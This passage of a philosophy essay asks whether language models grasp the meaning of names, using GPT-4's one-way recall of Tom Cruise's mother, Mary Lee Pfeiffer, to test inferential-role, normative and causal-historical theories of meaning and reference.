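How much of a name's meaning a model has also depends on which inferences we count. Suppose we list 20 inferences specific to Pfeiffer, ten that lead to her name and ten that start from it. If the model makes only the first ten, it has half of the name's inferential role. If we add 80 inferences that hold for any woman, and the model makes all of them, it has 90% of the role. The idea that meaning comes in degrees gives no reason to prefer either list.

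Søgaard faces a similar problem for whole systems. He points out that two pairs of words don't make an English-German dictionary, and that a world model likewise has to support more than a few inferences, but he admits that there is no principled cut-off for how many. GPT-4 would pass any reasonable cut-off, which may establish that it has inferential semantics in general, but not that it understands a particular rare name.

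Accepting partial meaning is reasonable but makes the theory hard to test, because almost any pattern of failures is compatible with some amount of meaning. A theorist could make a more specific claim by stating how much meaning a given purpose requires. For example, GPT-4's grasp of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" might be good enough for answering questions about Tom Cruise's family but not for writing Pfeiffer's biography.

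Edited models are harder for these theories to accommodate. If a model names Ann Keller as Cruise's mother but Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor who plays Ethan Hunt, the inferential role it gives "Cruise's mother" contains two conflicting links and isn't just incomplete. Saying that the phrase has less meaning than usual doesn't capture this conflict.

### Which inferences constitute meaning

A role theorist could also reply that only some inferences constitute meaning and that the ones models fail to make are not among them. Fodor and LePore challenge role theorists to say which inferences do constitute meaning. Typical candidates include the steps from "x is a dog" to "x is an animal" and from "x boiled y" to "y boiled". Fodor and LePore also note that if an inference helps constitute a word's meaning, learning the word involves learning that the inference holds. To know a word, a model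 must therefore know that every inference the theorist lists for it holds.

Reversing an identity is a strong candidate for the meaning of "is". Logicians usually characterise identity with two rules. Everything is identical to itself, and if a = b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. Reversal follows from these in three lines:

1. a = b (the premise)
2. a = a (everything is identical to itself)
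3. b = a (line 2 with its first "a" replaced by "b", which line 1 permits)

A theorist who counts both rules as part of the meaning of "is" could hardly treat reversal as optional. Ma and colleagues improved reversal in their experiments with the identity bridge, which also adds sentences like line 2. But they explain the improvement by the kind of weight matrix that training favours, so the resemblance to this proof doesn't show that the model follows it.

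*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences in natural languages are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different if we swap the two illnesses, and "night and day" suggests a contrast while "day and night" suggests relentless activity. Order affects emphasis and comparison in these examples, but if Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer must be Cruise's mother. If this asymmetry explained why models fail to reverse facts, they should also have trouble when the fact is in the prompt, and large models mostly don't.

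Given that success, the theorist can conclude that large models know what "is" means. She can add that the link from Pfeiffer to Cruise is not part of the meaning of Pfeiffer's name, since the name would have meant the same if Pfeiffer had never had children. GPT-4's failure would then be one of memory. This seems to me the natural verdict on the example, but it still needs a principle for deciding which inferences are part of a word's meaning.

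One possible principle is to count an inference as part of meaning if a model makes it reliably whenever the premises are in its prompt. This would wrongly include defeasible inferences, such as that someone's mother is married to their father. It may also leave out inferences that should count, since Gemini's reversals were less accurate with nonsense words.

Arai and Tsugawa discuss a further objection from Fodor and LePore. Someone might infer from "Bess is a brown cow" that Bess is dangerous, even though neither "brown" nor "cow" supports that inference. If all inferences contributed to meaning, the meaning of "brown cow" would not come from the meanings of its parts. Fodor and LePore conclude that the inference reflects facts about brown cows, not the meaning of the phrase.

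Arai and Tsugawa reply that this assumes a clear line between truths of meaning and truths about the world, which Quine questioned. They add that a language model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, with no sign of which kind each one is. But people also learn both kinds of sentence from other people's speech, so learning them in the same way doesn't show that there is no difference between them.

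Their reply also limits what a role theorist can say about the failures. If no line separates the inferences that constitute meaning from the rest, she can't dismiss the missing link from Pfeiffer to Cruise as a mere fact about the world. The link is part of the name's role, so she can say only that the name has partial meaning for the model.

### Errors against a norm

On a normative theory, asserting that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer commits a speaker to Cruise being Pfeiffer's child. A speaker who then claims not to know of any child of hers makes a mistake, but the name keeps its meaning. The edited model makes a worse mistake, because its answers imply that two different women are Cruise's mother.

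This reply needs a reason to think that the norm binds the model. Arai and Tsugawa find one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. They interpret negative feedback as a sanction, the means by which a community enforces its norms in Brandom's theory. The second model, called a reward model, learns by minimising

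loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Further training adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

This feedback doesn't fit the norm very well. If people prefer "Tom Cruise" to "I don't know" when the prompt asks for Pfeiffer's son, training favours "Tom Cruise", but it would do so even if the model had never named Cruise's mother. Each comparison covers two answers to one prompt, so the loss doesn't penalise contradictions between conversations. Feedback might also encourage the failure, because developers may train models to withhold information about private individuals. Feedback fits the norm better within a single conversation,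 where people can see a contradiction and mark it down.

Another possible objection is that feedback establishes only what a model does, not what it ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa answer that people inside a practice follow its norms, while an outside observer can describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. The users and raters of a language model take the inside view, since they treat a wrong answer as a mistake. The theorist still has to establish whether the model does too.

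*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that current language models do not understand, because understanding depends on normative statuses that they lack and that sophisticated behaviour can't replace. On this view, GPT-4's failure to name Pfeiffer's son would no more be a mistake than the gaps in what Brandom's parrot can do with "red". A model that learned to reverse every fact would still not understand, so the reversal curse would have no bearing on whether models understand.

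Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, draws on Brandom to focus on assertion, commitment and accountability. This suggests a more practical test. If a model replies "I don't know" when asked who Pfeiffer's son is, a user can repeat its earlier answer about Cruise's mother. That puts the fact in the prompt, so the model will probably accept that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son. To that extent, it responds to criticism as someone with a commitment should.

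But the correction lasts only for that conversation, and the next user who asks about Pfeiffer gets the original answer. If a person accepted the same correction every day and went back to her old answer the next morning, we would probably doubt that she had taken on a lasting commitment, even if we blamed her memory.

### Role in the prompt and memory in the weights

A theorist could also say that a word's inferential role in a model is how the model uses it in reasoning about the text in the prompt, and that the weights serve as memory. GPT-4 would then reason well about the text it is given but have a poorly indexed memory. Its difficulty with Pfeiffer would be in retrieving the stored fact. An edit would change one stored fact, and the theorist would expect the others to stay as they were.

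This view fits much of the evidence, including the benefit of written reasoning, which brings a stored fact into the context. Experiments by Yihua Zhu and colleagues also give it some support. Their very small models could apply the rule for inverse relations to new people in the prompt but could not answer questions about the consequences of stored facts, so a model can have the first ability without the second.

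However, memory and the ability to reason can't be cleanly separated in a language model. The model uses its weights at every step of processing the prompt, and information about the relation between "mother" and "son" is stored only in those weights. The theorist must treat some of what the weights contain as memory and some as the ability to reason. If she assigns everything specific to particular people to memory and everything general to the ability to reason, she is again deciding which inferences constitute meaning, and she faces Fodor and LePore's challenge again.

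The proposal also gives odd results for names. If a prompt contained only the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", the name would have almost no inferential role, apart from what its form suggests. It would gain a role if the user added a sentence about Cruise, and lose that role when the conversation ended. A temporary role may suit pronouns, or names in a made-up puzzle, but people ordinarily expect a name to keep its meaning between conversations.

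The proposal also creates a problem for anyone who adopted role semantics for Piantadosi and Hill's reasons. They argue that a model knows what "postage stamp" means because it connects stamps with letters and delivery. Those connections are in the weights, so users don't have to state them in the prompt. If the weights are only memory, this evidence concerns what the model remembers about stamps, not what the words mean to it. The proposal therefore preserves the meanings of "is" and "mother" but gives up much of the original case for attributing meanings to language models.

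### Whether the right role would be enough

Some critics argue that even a complete inferential role would not give a name its meaning. *The Content of Inference* (Kuhn, 2024) examines an argument by Mendelovici and Bourget that the things words refer to could be systematically swapped without affecting any inference.

Let p be Mary Lee Pfeiffer, c be Tom Cruise and q be some other woman. Let s be a function that exchanges p and q and leaves everyone else alone. Now reinterpret "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as a name for q, and "mother" as a new relation, mother\*, which holds between x and y exactly when s(x) is the mother of s(y). Then

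mother\*(q, c) ⇔ mother(s(q), s(c)) ⇔ mother(p, c)

The sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" is therefore true on the new interpretation exactly when it is true on the ordinary one. If we reinterpret every other relation in the same way, all true sentences stay true and all valid inferences stay valid. Even if a model could reverse every fact it learned, its inferences would not determine which of the two women the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" referred to.

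Kuhn extends the argument to theories that combine inferential role with another factor, such as causal contact with the world. He argues that the other factor alone would then determine reference, since the inferences still allow any exchange of referents that this factor does not rule out. But the inferences seem to help determine reference too. Suppose causal contact fixes that "Tom Cruise" refers to Cruise and "mother" to motherhood. If "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" must also refer to whoever makes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" true, it can refer only to Pfeiffer. On this mixed view, GPT-4's one-way knowledge, from the description to the name, would be enough for the name to refer to the right person.

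Kuhn finds inferentialism so plausible that, instead of rejecting it, he treats the argument as a reason to doubt the standard framework, in which the content of a name or predicate is an object or a set of objects.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise a similar objection about "and". A model might follow the rules for conjunction perfectly, but an electronic AND gate follows them too, and its inputs could be voltages. The rules give "and" its meaning only when it joins sentences that already express propositions, and they deny that a language model's sentences do. The same problem affects "is". Relations such as "is a cousin of" and "is as tall as" also hold in reverse, so the ability to reverse a statement does not by itself show that "is" expresses identity.

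Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that words have determinate meanings only when speakers have suitable intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They hold that language models lack such intentions, and that readers give the output a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. On this view, GPT-4's correct answer about Cruise's mother was as meaningless as its failed answers about her son. Role theorists will reject the premise about intentions. But the argument doesn't depend on gaps in a model's inferences, so fixing the reversal curse would not answer it.

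### Names and their history

Many philosophers think that a name refers through its causal history, whatever role it plays in a speaker's inferences. On the account associated with Saul Kripke, someone names a person, and each later speaker inherits the reference from those who taught them the name. A speaker can use "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

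Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models. They argue that the history of meaningful use behind the words models learn from is enough to fix what those words refer to. GPT-4's "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would then refer to Pfeiffer because the people who wrote its training text used the name for her, regardless of the direction in which GPT-4 could recall the fact. An edit wouldn't change the reference of "Tom Cruise" either, since people often say false things about a person and still refer to him. Søgaard thinks that a model's internal representations can also help to fix reference, but he finds the historical account more natural for proper names than for words such as colour terms.

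Researchers disagree about whether a model can join such a chain. Kripke required a new speaker to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because she likes the sound has not inherited the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention would have to be very slight, little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that a model can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that many cases call for more specific intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also rejects the idea, which it attributes to Steffen Koch, that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but it holds that the model's output can still be meaningful and true or false.

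Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of an intention. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe this view, a name used by a system can denote the main causal source of the information associated with the name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the name may have no main source, or may refer to a famous boxer even when the model is talking to someone else. The name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises a similar difficulty, because a model reads it in pieces and most text containing "Pfeiffer" is presumably about the actress Michelle Pfeiffer. The theory has to apply to the whole name, so it needs an account of what in the network corresponds to that name.

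A purely historical theory also leaves out differences that seem to matter for understanding. Søgaard imagines two models trained on the same text that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental connection between Benny and doors. Their words have the same history, but the first model seems to understand the sentence better. Similarly, two models might be trained on the same documents about Pfeiffer, but only one might be able to use the fact when prompted with her name.

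"Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same substance but can differ in inferential role. Similarly, GPT-4 could get from "Tom Cruise's mother" to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" but not from the name back to the description, although both refer to one woman. A theory that treats reference and inferential role as separate factors can describe this difference, while a theory that mentions only reference cannot. On a two-factor theory, GPT-4's use of the name could refer to Pfeiffer even if the name supports very few inferences, most of them available only when the model starts from her son.
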